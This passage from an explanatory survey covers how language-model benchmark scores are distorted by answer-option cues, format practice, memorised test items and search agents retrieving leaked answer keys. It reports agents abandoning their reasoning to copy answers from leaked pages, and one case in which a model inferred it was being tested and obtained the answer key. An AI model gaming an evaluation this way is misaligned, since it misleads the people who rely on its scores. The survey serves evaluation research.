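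In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) are more critical of multiple choice. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question, then tested it on questions it had not trained on.

| Benchmark | Blind guessing | Options only, after training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
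| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |

Attempts to make benchmarks harder have often added cues to the right answer. MMLU-Pro raised the number of options from four to ten, using a language model to write the extra wrong ones. This made guessing harder but also gave the small model more cues, perhaps because the machine-written options had a recognisable style. The small model also scored higher on GoldenSwag, a corrected selection from HellaSwag, than on the original (93% against 87%).

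These figures show how much information the options contain, but not how much of it a model uses when it can also read the question. An untrained Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues still treat any above-chance score from the options as a reason to doubt the benchmark. In BenchMarker, Balepur and colleagues argue that this overstates the problem. They count a question as having a shortcut only if models can answer it from the options even when they guess wrongly what the question was. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, this reduced the share of suspect questions from 83% to 6%.

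The 6% is probably too low, because a model trained on TruthfulQA could reconstruct the question from its options, and BenchMarker would then class the success as harmless. This is a real possibility, since the same audit found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions online. The share of shortcuts on that benchmark probably lies between the two figures.

BenchMarker is a program that uses language models to look for shortcuts, writing errors and questions that appear online. The researchers ran it on up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks, then tested ten models on the same questions. Average accuracy was 77% both on questions with shortcuts and on those without. On questions that broke at least two of 19 rules for writing exam questions, it was 75%, compared with 83% on the rest. Removing the badly written questions moved some models by up to two places in the ranking, while removing those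 with shortcuts moved none.

Errors in how questions are written are a case of Messick's irrelevant difficulty, and revising a test can introduce new ones. One MMLU-Pro question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The keyed answer is "zero", but the language model that wrote the extra options added "does not change", which means the same thing. Models that know the answer are split between the two, and the benchmark marks those that choose "does not change" as wrong.

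Testers can avoid cues in the answer options by not showing the options. Chandak and colleagues had models write their own answers and a second model judge whether each answer matched the correct one. They checked this method on difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can verify exactly. The second model's judgments agreed with the program's at 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Multiple-choice scores for the same problems agreed with the program's results at only 0.26, mostly because models picked the right option for problems they couldn't solve without seeing the options.

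On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by more than 20% without the options, and the best models scored 60%. Guessing, rather than subtle cues in the options, could explain part of the drop. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses blindly among four options on the rest would score 70% on average. Partial knowledge can raise the score further, since a model that rules out two wrong options has a 50% chance of guessing correctly. Removing the options also changed the ranking, and several open-weight models fell. The comparison left out more than half of the questions because they make no sense without their options, so it can't show how well multiple choice works for that kind of question.

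### Practice with the format

Even a well-written question favours someone who has met many others like it. A change of format can show how much this matters, because everyone who switches loses that familiarity. Backes and Cowan (2019), in *Is the Pen Mightier Than the Keyboard?*, studied Massachusetts schools as some districts moved a state test from paper to computer. In the first year, pupils tested on computer scored about 0.10 standard deviations lower in mathematics and 0.25 lower in English than comparable pupils tested on paper. The English penalty is larger than the average benefit Steger and colleagues found from unsupervised testing. In the second year of computer testing, the penalty was about a third as large in mathematics and half as large in English.

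Unfamiliarity seems the most likely reason for a penalty that shrinks so quickly, though schools may also have improved their equipment or how they ran the test. Either way, a district that switched would have appeared to teach worse in the first year and better in the second.

Language models can differ much more in how well prepared they are. Developers may add question-and-answer exercises, much like a school's practice papers, to the text used in the first stage of training (*pretraining*). They may also choose that text by checking which mixture gives the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call these practices *training on the test task*. They don't consider them cheating, since the model may never see a question from the test itself.

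Developers can systematically select training data that resembles a benchmark. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that compares a sample of ten million web documents with benchmark questions, trains a classifier on the results, and uses it to select the most similar documents from the whole collection. Even the best matches are only moderately similar to the questions, so a search for copied test questions would flag few of them.

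Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues examined 56 models and divided them into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after it, when developers had begun to report such practices. Newer models might do better simply because they are larger or have had more training, so the researchers compared models that had used the same amount of computation. They fitted this equation to the scores:

accuracy = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θN

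Here *C* is the computation used in pretraining, *r* is the score from blind guessing, and *c* is the point at which models begin to score above *r*. Beyond that point, accuracy rises by α for each unit increase in log *C*. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of newer models over older ones pretrained with the same computation.

The advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, the benchmark of school mathematics problems. The researchers then gave every model the same further training (*fine-tuning*) on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. None of this material came from the tests. They then tested the models again.

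| Comparison | Gap before equal practice (points) | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer and older models, GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without practice, MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models with and without practice, GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Newer and older models, ARC as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| Newer and older models, HellaSwag as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

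The middle two rows show a check on the method. The researchers took only older models and gave practice to one set of copies, which produced a gap much like the one between older and newer models. Giving both sets more practice then removed the gap.

The last two rows help separate the effect of format from that of knowledge. Evaluators normally score ARC and HellaSwag by the *cloze* method, in which the model is given only the question and the scoring program checks which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation. Newer models had almost no advantage on either benchmark when scored this way. When the researchers listed the options with letters, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 11 or 12 points on the same questions. Switching MMLU to cloze scoring cut their lead there to 0.8 points. The newer models seem to have been better at answering multiple-choice questions without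 knowing more about the subjects.

The result for mathematics is harder to interpret because practising on 600,000 problems may well teach a model both mathematics and the format of the test. If the older models learned mathematics from this practice, the original 19-point gap was partly a real difference in skill, which the practice then removed. Comparing models after equal practice shows what each can do with the same preparation, but someone choosing a model to use now may care more about how it performs without that practice.

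Giving models equal practice also requires suitable material. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, note that the practice set for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, consists largely of reading comprehension. In their trials on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, a model's accuracy varied by more than 16% depending on its practice material. They therefore let models practise on the test's own questions without the answers. Each model first trains on a single solved example to learn the format. It then answers every question repeatedly, and the training rewards answers that match its most common answer to that question.

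Wang and Heckel applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, and to versions that other researchers had trained further to improve its reasoning. In the published results, those versions beat the original by an average of 27 points. After all the models had equal practice with the format, the gap almost disappeared. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on the outputs of a much stronger model, kept a consistent lead, so format practice can't explain every improvement.

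Models that practised on half of the test questions did almost as well on the other half, which suggests that seeing the questions beforehand did little to inflate their scores. A bigger difficulty is that rewarding a model for consistent answers might also make it reason better. The 27-point difference nearly disappeared, which shows that the original model could reach a similar level with very little outside help, but not that it already reasoned that well before the practice.

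Unfamiliarity with a test can also make a model look incapable. Wang and Heckel found that models scored poorly at first on a benchmark of clinical diagnosis, but reached accuracy comparable to doctors' after practising in the same way. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that even the largest model in Pythia, an older family, did no better than chance on MMLU before practice. Afterwards, Pythia's scores rose with model size at about the same rate as those of other models.

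Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training a model on the test task to training at altitude, which gave runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The researchers propose likewise letting all models train on the test task, because they doubt that anyone can reliably detect or prevent it.

### Sensitivity to wording

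Small changes to the instructions can also alter a model's score. If the scoring program rejects a reasonable answer because of its form, the scoring is at fault rather than the model. In their 2024 experiments, which left out the questions, Balepur and colleagues sometimes received impossible answers, such as "E" when there were four options. They gave each of these a quarter of a mark, the expected score for a random guess, because the strange prompt was probably to blame. Marking the same answers wrong would have lowered the scores, although it didn't change the conclusions.

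In other cases the model does choose the wrong option, but for reasons unrelated to the subject. Small models, for example, often favour option A regardless of its content. A low mark on a chemistry test then reflects how poorly the model handles multiple choice and is a misleading measure of how much chemistry it knows.

A model may also be able to use a fact in some question formats before others. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested a model's knowledge of facts in several formats throughout its training. The model became competent at completing sentences after 70,000 training steps, at open questions after 85,000 and at multiple choice after 99,000. It couldn't handle a negated form of multiple choice until step 868,000. For most of its training, then, whether the model appeared to know a fact could depend on the format of the question.

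An evaluator can begin to separate these causes by having a person regrade the same outputs. If the score changes, the scoring rule was at fault. If the answers are still wrong, giving the model a little practice with the format will show whether unfamiliarity was the cause. Errors that remain after both checks are better evidence of a weakness in the ability itself. This reasoning applies to claims about what a model knows, but a product that gives a bad answer to a customer's carelessly worded request has a real fault, even if the model might have done better with a better prompt.

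No single scoring method removes the problem. Cloze scoring hid the advantage of practice in multiple choice, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues prefer it for tests of knowledge. But when Chandak and colleagues tried it on MATH, its agreement with the exact check was only 0.07, little better than chance. Cloze scoring also prevents a model from working through a problem before answering, as many recent models need to do.

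### Remembered questions

Remembering a test's actual questions helps only with that test, whereas practice papers help with any test of the same kind. Training contamination, where test questions end up in a model's training data, is hard to measure from outside because most developers don't publish that data. Researchers often check instead whether the questions are on the web, where they could have been collected for training.

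The BenchMarker audit found 45% of MMLU questions, 39% of ARC questions and nearly half of TruthfulQA questions online. The ten models averaged 81% on questions that were online and 76% on the others. This five-point difference is weak evidence of memorisation because it pools all 12 benchmarks, and models did better on the online questions in only four of them. MMLU had one of the larger gaps (85% against 75%), but the questions that teachers and students copy onto study websites may also be the more familiar ones. Removing every question found online did not change the ranking of the models.

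OpenAI had more direct evidence when it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of programming skill. Each problem gives a model a description of a bug in real public software and the code from before the bug was fixed. The model has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI published this version of SWE-bench in 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 problems and selected 500. By early 2026, the best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for abandoning the benchmark.

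One was that many of the hidden tests were faulty. Engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked the model to provide.

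The other reason was contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash over as many as 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. Each could reproduce details of at least some problems or their official solutions. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini produced part of the problem's description and the exact fix. Claude reproduced a comment from the original code word for word.

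These two faults are worse together, because a model that has memorized the official solution may pass a test that demands an unmentioned function name, while a capable programmer who has never seen the solution will fail it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required adding a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django, the software in question, had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1.

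Those 31 problems are 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the best score had risen in six months. The rise may have had a different cause, but memory could easily account for gains of that size near the top. The faulty problems also limit how high a model can score without remembering the answers. Fifty-nine per cent of 138 is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that fails all of them can't score above about 84%.

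OpenAI didn't say how many of the 500 problems each model had memorized, so nobody can subtract the effect of memory from the published scores. GPT-5 also had the official solutions while it questioned the other models and might have revealed information from them, although OpenAI used another model to check its strongest examples for this. The Django case is less clear than the recited repairs because a programmer who knows the software well might also remember its release notes, and that would usually count as expertise. Here, that knowledge distorts the result because the task is set before the feature existed.

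OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for now. The same questioning found some memorized material there too, but less often, and no model reproduced a complete official solution. When a benchmark is made from public software, agents can also look up the fix during the test if it is still in the project's history.

### Searching for an answer the model already knows

Even on a test of web search, a model can answer many questions without searching. BrowseComp, a leading benchmark of this kind, has 1,266 questions that are meant to require persistent browsing. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested models on these questions without search tools, giving each model four attempts at a question and counting it as solved if any attempt was correct. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the questions this way.

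The effect on comparisons is easiest to see in two models with similar results:

| Model | Solved without tools | Added by tools | Solved with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 28.5 points | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20.4% | 49.4 points | 69.8% |

MiniMax has a slightly higher total, but searching raised DeepSeek's score much more. Someone using the last column to pick the model that is better at finding unfamiliar information could easily pick the wrong one.

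Most of the BrowseComp answers that a model gets right without searching need not come from contamination in the strict sense. The questions are about fixed historical facts, and a model trained on much of the web may have learned many of those facts without having seen the questions. That knowledge is useful to someone who wants a correct answer, and is a confound only when the score is taken as evidence of skill at searching.

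*LiveBrowseComp* also tested models with the search tool in place but every document that supported the right answer removed. Six models that had solved an average of 26.1% of the questions without tools solved only 6.2% in this test. The paper interprets this as evidence that agents guess from memory and then use search to confirm the guess. The drop fits that account, but it could also have occurred because some of the remaining documents were chosen to be misleading and because agents dropped guesses they found no support for, much as a careful researcher would.

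More than half of the agents' searches also began from ideas that first appeared in their own reasoning rather than in anything they had found. This is weaker evidence of a fault, since people also search by guessing and then checking. When a search did return a document supporting the answer, the agents used it less than a third of the time, which is a clearer problem.

To reduce the role of memory, the researchers wrote 335 new questions, each depending on an obscure fact published in the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With tools, 11 models averaged between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. Individual models dropped by 14 to 36 points. Human searchers solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, so the new questions don't seem to be harder in general. They could still be harder for the models, for instance if the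 models' search engine covers recent and obscure pages poorly.

Some models ranked differently on the new questions. GLM 5.1 scored 68.0% on BrowseComp and DeepSeek v3.2 scored 51.4%, but on the new questions DeepSeek led by 37.6% to 33.9%. The same three models (GPT 5.4, Seed 2.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) took the top three places on both benchmarks. The rank correlation between BrowseComp and the new benchmark was 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. With only 11 models, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance, so the evidence for a change in ranking is much weaker than the evidence for a fall in scores.

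Models trained after the facts became public may know the answers to the new questions, so evaluators will need to repeat the test without tools for each new model and replace the questions as they age.

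## How often do AI systems with web search find the test's own answers?

Researchers post benchmarks on public websites so that others can download them, and an agent with a search tool can often open the same pages during the test, where it may find the questions and answers. Building a benchmark on very recent facts, as LiveBrowseComp does, keeps a model from answering from memory but doesn't prevent an agent from looking up posted answers.

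*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) named this problem *search-time contamination*. It occurs when a search during the test returns clues to an answer from material derived from the test itself. A page that contains the answer counts only if it came from such material. Suppose a question asks which drug treats a rare infection. An agent that finds the drug in a medical handbook has done ordinary research, but the search is contaminated if it returns a spreadsheet with the same question and the correct option marked.

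Han and colleagues describe a case in which Sonar Deep Research, an agent from the search company Perplexity, answered a question from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard questions written by experts. The agent received the same prompt as a model without search, and it worked out a wrong answer. Its search also returned a page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets. The exam's makers restrict access to their official copy there, but another user had uploaded an unrestricted copy with the answers. The agent compared its answer with the one on the page and submitted the latter.

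*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from MedQA, a benchmark of US medical licensing exam questions. While working through a question, an agent called Tongyi Deep Research opened a page on Chegg, a homework-help site, that contained the question and its answer. It abandoned its own reasoning and adopted that answer, but at first picked the wrong option and corrected itself a turn or two later. This can happen when an agent copies the answer's letter, because such sites often list the options in a different order from the benchmark.

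Finding the answer key doesn't always change the result. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had already found the answer to a question about an author's career in independent sources. After identifying the question as a possible benchmark item, it searched for the exact wording and found a dataset record with the same answer. The number of contaminated answers can therefore overstate the number of undeserved marks. Reported contamination rates range from zero to well over 60% of the items, depending on the agent and the benchmark, but the largest measured change in a total score from blocking the leaks is about five percentage points.

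### Three search agents on three benchmarks

Han and colleagues tested three Perplexity agents in May and June 2025 on HLE, SimpleQA (4,326 short factual questions) and GPQA (the graduate-level science benchmark). They ran GPQA four times. They counted an answer as contaminated if the agent had retrieved a Hugging Face copy of the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Sonar Pro | Sonar Reasoning Pro | Sonar Deep Research |
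|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 3.4% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| SimpleQA | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| GPQA | 2.3% | 1.9% | 4.2% |

A short program did the counting by looking for web addresses that contained "huggingface" and an abbreviation of the benchmark's name. It didn't read the pages, so it could both overcount and undercount. The letters "hle" also occur in "athlete", so a sports dataset with that word in its address would count as a copy of HLE. The program would miss a copy whose address spelled out "humanitys-last-exam". It also ignored every site except Hugging Face, which Han and colleagues consider its main weakness, so the true rates were probably higher.

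The rates also may not hold for other companies' products. Han and colleagues tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. They suspect that the agents' search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. If so, the agents avoided contamination because of a technical limitation that their developers could remove.

On HLE, Sonar Pro was over 10 points more accurate on the contaminated questions than on the others, and Sonar Deep Research was about 20 points more accurate. These gaps don't prove that the copies helped, because the contaminated questions might have been easier. When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and gave the agents the contaminated questions again, accuracy fell by about 15 points. This is much better evidence, because the questions were identical and only the available pages had changed.

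A loss of 15 points on 3.4% of the questions lowers the overall exam score by about half a point. That is small, but developers compete over small differences on HLE. Han and colleagues mention that OpenAI's o3 led its o4-mini by only 2.2 points. Half a point wouldn't reverse that order, but it could reverse the order of two models with closer scores. Han and colleagues are more concerned that nobody can trust scores from agents with web access the way they trusted scores from models without it.

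To see how much other pages contributed, the researchers ran all three benchmarks under five search conditions.

| Condition | What the agent could search | Accuracy on HLE and SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The whole web | Highest |
| No search | Nothing | Far lower; for Sonar Deep Research, about a third of the default on HLE and under half on SimpleQA |
| Hugging Face blocked | Everything else | Slightly below the default |
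| Only Hugging Face | That site alone | Well below the date cutoff |
| Date cutoff | Pages from before the benchmark's release | Below the default, but well above no search |

Searching clearly helped a great deal, and little of the benefit came from Hugging Face. The rest could have come from honest research, from copies of the questions on other sites, or from both. The date cutoff was meant to separate these, because a page older than the benchmark can't have copied it. Scores fell under the cutoff, especially for Sonar Deep Research on HLE, so newer pages must have supplied some of the correct answers. But newer pages also include new research unrelated to the exam. Perplexity's date filter is also imperfect, because it relies on publication dates that some pages lack.

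GPQA scores barely changed across the five conditions, even when the agents couldn't search at all. Apparently, the agents could use what they already knew to answer most of the questions they got right, so finding leaked answers would have added little to their scores. GPQA's questions were also meant to be hard to answer with a web search, which limited how much legitimate searching could raise scores.

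The contaminated GPQA answers were, if anything, slightly less accurate than the others, possibly because agents search more on questions they find hard and so come across more copies of them. But when Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, Sonar Deep Research lost accuracy on its contaminated GPQA answers. Its overall GPQA score stayed stable because the loss affected only 74 of 1,781 answers.

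### Three levels of leakage in medical benchmarks

Wang and colleagues wanted a finer measure than a list of web addresses. A page on Hugging Face may contain a benchmark's questions without their answers, and a student forum may contain both. They distinguished three levels of leakage:

- *Benchmark metadata leakage* means that the search results include an address that names the benchmark, or that belongs to a site likely to host its questions. The agent may not have opened the page.
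- *Question-context leakage* means that a retrieved page contains the wording of the question, or the passage from which someone wrote it, but not the answer.
- *Explicit answer leakage* means that a retrieved page contains both the question and the correct answer.

The researchers identified metadata by matching web addresses against a list of patterns, and question context by measuring the longest stretch of text that the page shared with the question. They used another language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to check pages for leaked answers. They instructed it to flag a page only if the page repeated the question word for word and paired it with the correct answer, so a similar practice question about a different patient didn't count. When people checked the model's judgments on 160 questions from one benchmark, it had found 83% of the leaks and raised no false alarms. On MedQA, about 95% of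 the leaks it flagged were real.

Most of the experiments used Tongyi Deep Research because its full transcripts are open to inspection. The agent answered 6,803 questions from six benchmarks. The shares in this table are calculated from the counts Wang and colleagues published.

| Benchmark | Items | Suspicious address in results | Answer leaked | Accuracy, search off | Accuracy, search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
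| MedQA | 1,273 | 31.5% | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| MMLU (medical subjects) | 544 | 29.8% | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74.5% | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 40.6% | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |
| HLE-149 | 149 | 48.3% | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 31.9% | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |

MedMCQA stands out, with leaked answers for almost a quarter of its questions. The questions come from Indian medical entrance exams, and exam-preparation sites have copied them widely. MedQA is two years older but had a much lower rate, so age alone doesn't explain the difference. MedXpertQA and HLE-149 (a carefully checked set of biology and chemistry questions from HLE) both date from 2025, but some of their answers had already leaked, partly through research papers that discussed the questions.

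When an answer leaked, the agent usually got the question right. It was correct on about 95% of the leaked questions in MedMCQA and 97% in MedQA, but only 17 of 23 in MedXpertQA, where each question has ten options. Even when the answer is on the page, the agent may not use it or may match it to the wrong option.

Wang and colleagues also compared the agent's working answer just before each leak with its answer one turn later.

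| Benchmark | Leaks | Correct before | Correct one turn later |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 39 | 7.7% | 89.7% |
| MMLU (medical subjects) | 56 | 17.9% | 82.1% |
| MedMCQA | 769 | 19.3% | 79.5% |
| MedXpertQA | 25 | 8.0% | 48.0% |
| HLE-149 | 5 | 20.0% | 100.0% |
| Medbullets | 10 | 0.0% | 80.0% |

The "before" figures in these jumps are misleadingly low because the researchers counted a turn as wrong if the agent hadn't stated an answer yet. Tongyi Deep Research gets 89% of MedQA right without search, so it is hard to believe that it could have answered only 8% of these questions before the leak. The jumps show that the agent tends to stop deliberating and commit to an answer once it sees an answer key, but not how often it would have reached the same answer without one.

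A second analysis has the same difficulty. It uses a method from medical research to estimate how finding a leaked answer changes an agent's chance of reaching its first correct answer on each later turn. That chance was 2.2 to 8.9 times as high after a leak, depending on the benchmark. The highest figure comes from HLE-149, which had only three leaked questions, and its confidence interval runs from about 2.5 to 32. On Medbullets, the effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

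The simplest way to estimate how much the leaks added to the total scores is to drop every question with a leaked answer. Based on the published figures, this lowers the MedMCQA score from 87.3% to about 84.7% and each of the other five scores by less than two points. Searching had raised accuracy on MedMCQA by about 15 points, so most of that gain would remain. This estimate, like most of the study, assumes that the leaked questions were about as hard as the others.

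### Finding the question without the answer

When its search results included a suspicious address, the agent did better on four of the six benchmarks but worse on MedQA and MedMCQA, which suggests that contamination does not simply raise scores. On MedMCQA, it correctly answered 86.1% of the questions with a suspicious address and 90.2% of those without one.

Part of the reason is that a suspicious address is very weak evidence of a leak. The list of patterns included every page on the software-sharing site GitHub and addresses containing ordinary words such as "test", "quiz" and "question". Many of these pages must have been harmless, and the agent didn't necessarily open them. If an address does belong to the benchmark, the agent learns where its question came from, but that doesn't help it diagnose a patient.

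Finding the question didn't reliably help either. In MedMCQA, the agent found the question but never its answer in 115 cases, and it was correct in only 61.7% of them. A page with just the question mostly repeats what the agent already has. It can even distract the agent if it keeps looking for the answer key instead of thinking about the medicine. Question pages may be useful mainly because they lead to other pages that have the answer. On four benchmarks, an agent that had found the question was 2.5 to 6.7 times as likely to find the answer on a later turn.

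An agent can stop early if it knows the answer but keeps searching if it is stuck, and each further search is another chance to find a copy of the question. The questions with leaks are therefore partly the ones the agent found difficult and would have done badly on anyway, so its results on them don't show that finding the question made it worse. The opposite bias is also possible, since students may copy the most familiar questions most often, and those could be the easy ones.

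Wang and colleagues assumed that the groups they compared were equally difficult. Without this assumption, a difference in accuracy between the groups could come from the leaks, the questions' difficulty or both, and even its direction is hard to interpret. Han and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the agents the same questions with and without access to Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues could have partly checked their assumption, because their agent also took all six benchmarks with search turned off. If the leaked questions were harder, accuracy on them should have been lower without search too, but the paper reports only overall scores for that condition.

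The assumption affects the paper's main result, that contamination can inflate performance by up to 4%. This figure matches the HLE-149 results, where the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on the questions without a suspicious address. Only three of the 149 questions had leaked answers, so leaks explain at most two points of the four-point difference, even if the agent would have failed all three questions without them. The rest is probably due to a difference in difficulty.

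### The same benchmark with different agents

A benchmark's contamination rate depends on which agent is tested. Wang and colleagues gave the first 100 MedQA questions to three commercial agents. The agents' full transcripts weren't available, so the researchers checked the pages that each agent listed as visited. Google's Gemini Deep Research had visited a page containing both the question and its answer for 60 of the 100 questions, Step Deep Research for 9, and Valyu Deep Research for none. Wang and colleagues suggest that Step's search tool is oriented toward Chinese pages and that Valyu's draws on selected professional sources.

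Search gave Gemini access to the answers to 60 questions, a leakage rate of 60%. This made almost no difference to its total score, which was 99% with search and 97% without it. Some of its correct answers without search may come from training contamination, which turning off search does not remove.

Valyu did not have a clean record on PubMedQA, a benchmark of yes, no or maybe questions based on the abstracts of medical papers. Wang and colleagues give its leakage rate there as 78% in one place and as 65 questions out of 100 in another. Either figure is high, but it is debatable whether this was leakage. The ordinary version of PubMedQA supplies the abstract along with the question, so an agent that finds the abstract has recovered material that the test's makers meant it to have. The abstract is also older than the benchmark, so it doesn't fit Han and colleagues' definition, which covers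 only material derived from the test. A page that pairs the exact question with its answer is a much clearer case of leakage.

### Corrections to BrowseComp scores

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), released with Claude Opus 4.6, records two ways of correcting the model's BrowseComp score for contamination. In March 2026, a month after the release, Anthropic rechecked the results with a better method for detecting unintended solutions.

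Its highest score came from a multi-agent set-up, in which one agent divides up the work and others do the searching. The new check flagged 11 questions. Anthropic blocked the pages that had leaked the answers and reran those questions, and 8 of the answers were still correct. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For the single-agent version, the check flagged three questions that an earlier check had missed. Anthropic marked these wrong without rerunning them, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

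Both corrections removed three correct answers, or 0.24 points, but they rest on different assumptions. Marking an answer wrong assumes that the agent would have failed without the leak. If Anthropic had done this in the multi-agent run, the score would have dropped to about 85.9%, and the model would have lost credit for eight questions that it could answer with the leaks blocked. Leaving the answers alone assumes that the agent would have succeeded without the leak. Rerunning the questions with the leaks blocked tests whether it does.

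But this is only one observation, and agents don't give the same answer every time. If an agent gets each hard question right in three runs out of four, only about 8 of 11 correct answers would be correct again on a second attempt, even if no page had leaked. So either contamination or ordinary variation could explain the three lost answers. A correct answer on the rerun also doesn't prove that the agent found it by searching. Pang and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of BrowseComp's questions without tools.

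Anthropic made a similar correction to its HLE score with tools. It had blocked a list of websites in advance, had another Claude model check every transcript for contamination, and reviewed the flagged ones by hand. With a better check, it found three more cases, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* reports that in two of the 1,266 BrowseComp tasks, the model inferred that it was being tested and obtained the answer key.

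Some agents' scores need larger corrections. Pang and colleagues measured contamination in five openly available agents on BrowseComp. They flagged a run only if the agent had looked on a benchmark-related site and a language model judged that the returned page closely matched the question. They then blocked such pages and compared the results.

| Agent | Runs with a leak | Accuracy on those, leaks open | Accuracy on those, leaks blocked | Total score, leaks open | Total score, leaks blocked |
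|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% | 51.9% | 71.3% | 70.8% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 64.2% | 64.1% |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% | 75.4% | 70.2% | 69.6% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 68.6% | 65.9% |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 63.4% | 58.3% |

The share of runs with a leak is a poor guide to how much a score drops when leaks are blocked. Apodex-mini had more leaks than DeepSeek-V4-Flash but lost fewer points, because it could answer most of the affected questions without them. Agents-A1 lost over five points because it had leaks most often and depended on them most. Every agent still got roughly half to three-quarters of the affected questions right after the block, much like Claude's 8 out of 11, so marking every contaminated answer wrong would have lowered all five scores too much.

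The five agents stayed in the same order, but Agents-A1 fell behind Glasseeker-9B, which scored 61.6%. Pang and colleagues built Glasseeker-9B, so they had some interest in a strict rule. Their block also covered Hugging Face's dataset pages and GitHub repositories in general, and it filtered searches that contained a benchmark's name, so some of the drop in scores may come from losing access to legitimate pages.

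### Where the answers turn up

Besides copies of the dataset, agents in the transcripts that Pang and colleagues examined found answers in research papers that printed benchmark questions as examples, and in logs of earlier agents taking the same test. One agent opened a GitHub discussion where someone had pointed out a misspelling in BrowseComp's answer key. The agent repeated the corrected spelling in its reasoning, but the judge still marked its final answer wrong.

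In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found the same thing on AssistantBench, a benchmark of everyday web tasks. They used a language model to search their agents' transcripts for shortcuts. In eight cases, an agent had found the official answer, either in a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face or on arXiv, where researchers post their papers.

Transcripts are the best evidence of contamination, but publishing them can cause more of it. Han and colleagues warned that shared search logs put benchmark questions in new places where later agents can find them. They still released the complete logs of their own experiments on Hugging Face so that others could check the results.

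## What happens when the solution is within an agent's reach on coding and security tests?

Most of the leaked answers in web-search tests came from pages where someone had copied the test. But for many coding and security tests, the solutions were public before the benchmark existed. SWE-bench and its successors use bugs that programmers have already fixed in public software. Cybench, a widely used security benchmark, uses 40 puzzles from past hacking contests.

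Old problems are convenient for test builders. A fixed bug comes with a description of the fault and tests that can check a new repair, and the existing fix proves that a repair is possible. A contest puzzle has a correct answer that a program can check. But the fix stays in the project's public records because other programmers need it, and contestants often publish explanations of their solutions. Han and colleagues tried a date filter that hides pages newer than the benchmark, but it would leave much of this material visible.

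### Later versions of the code

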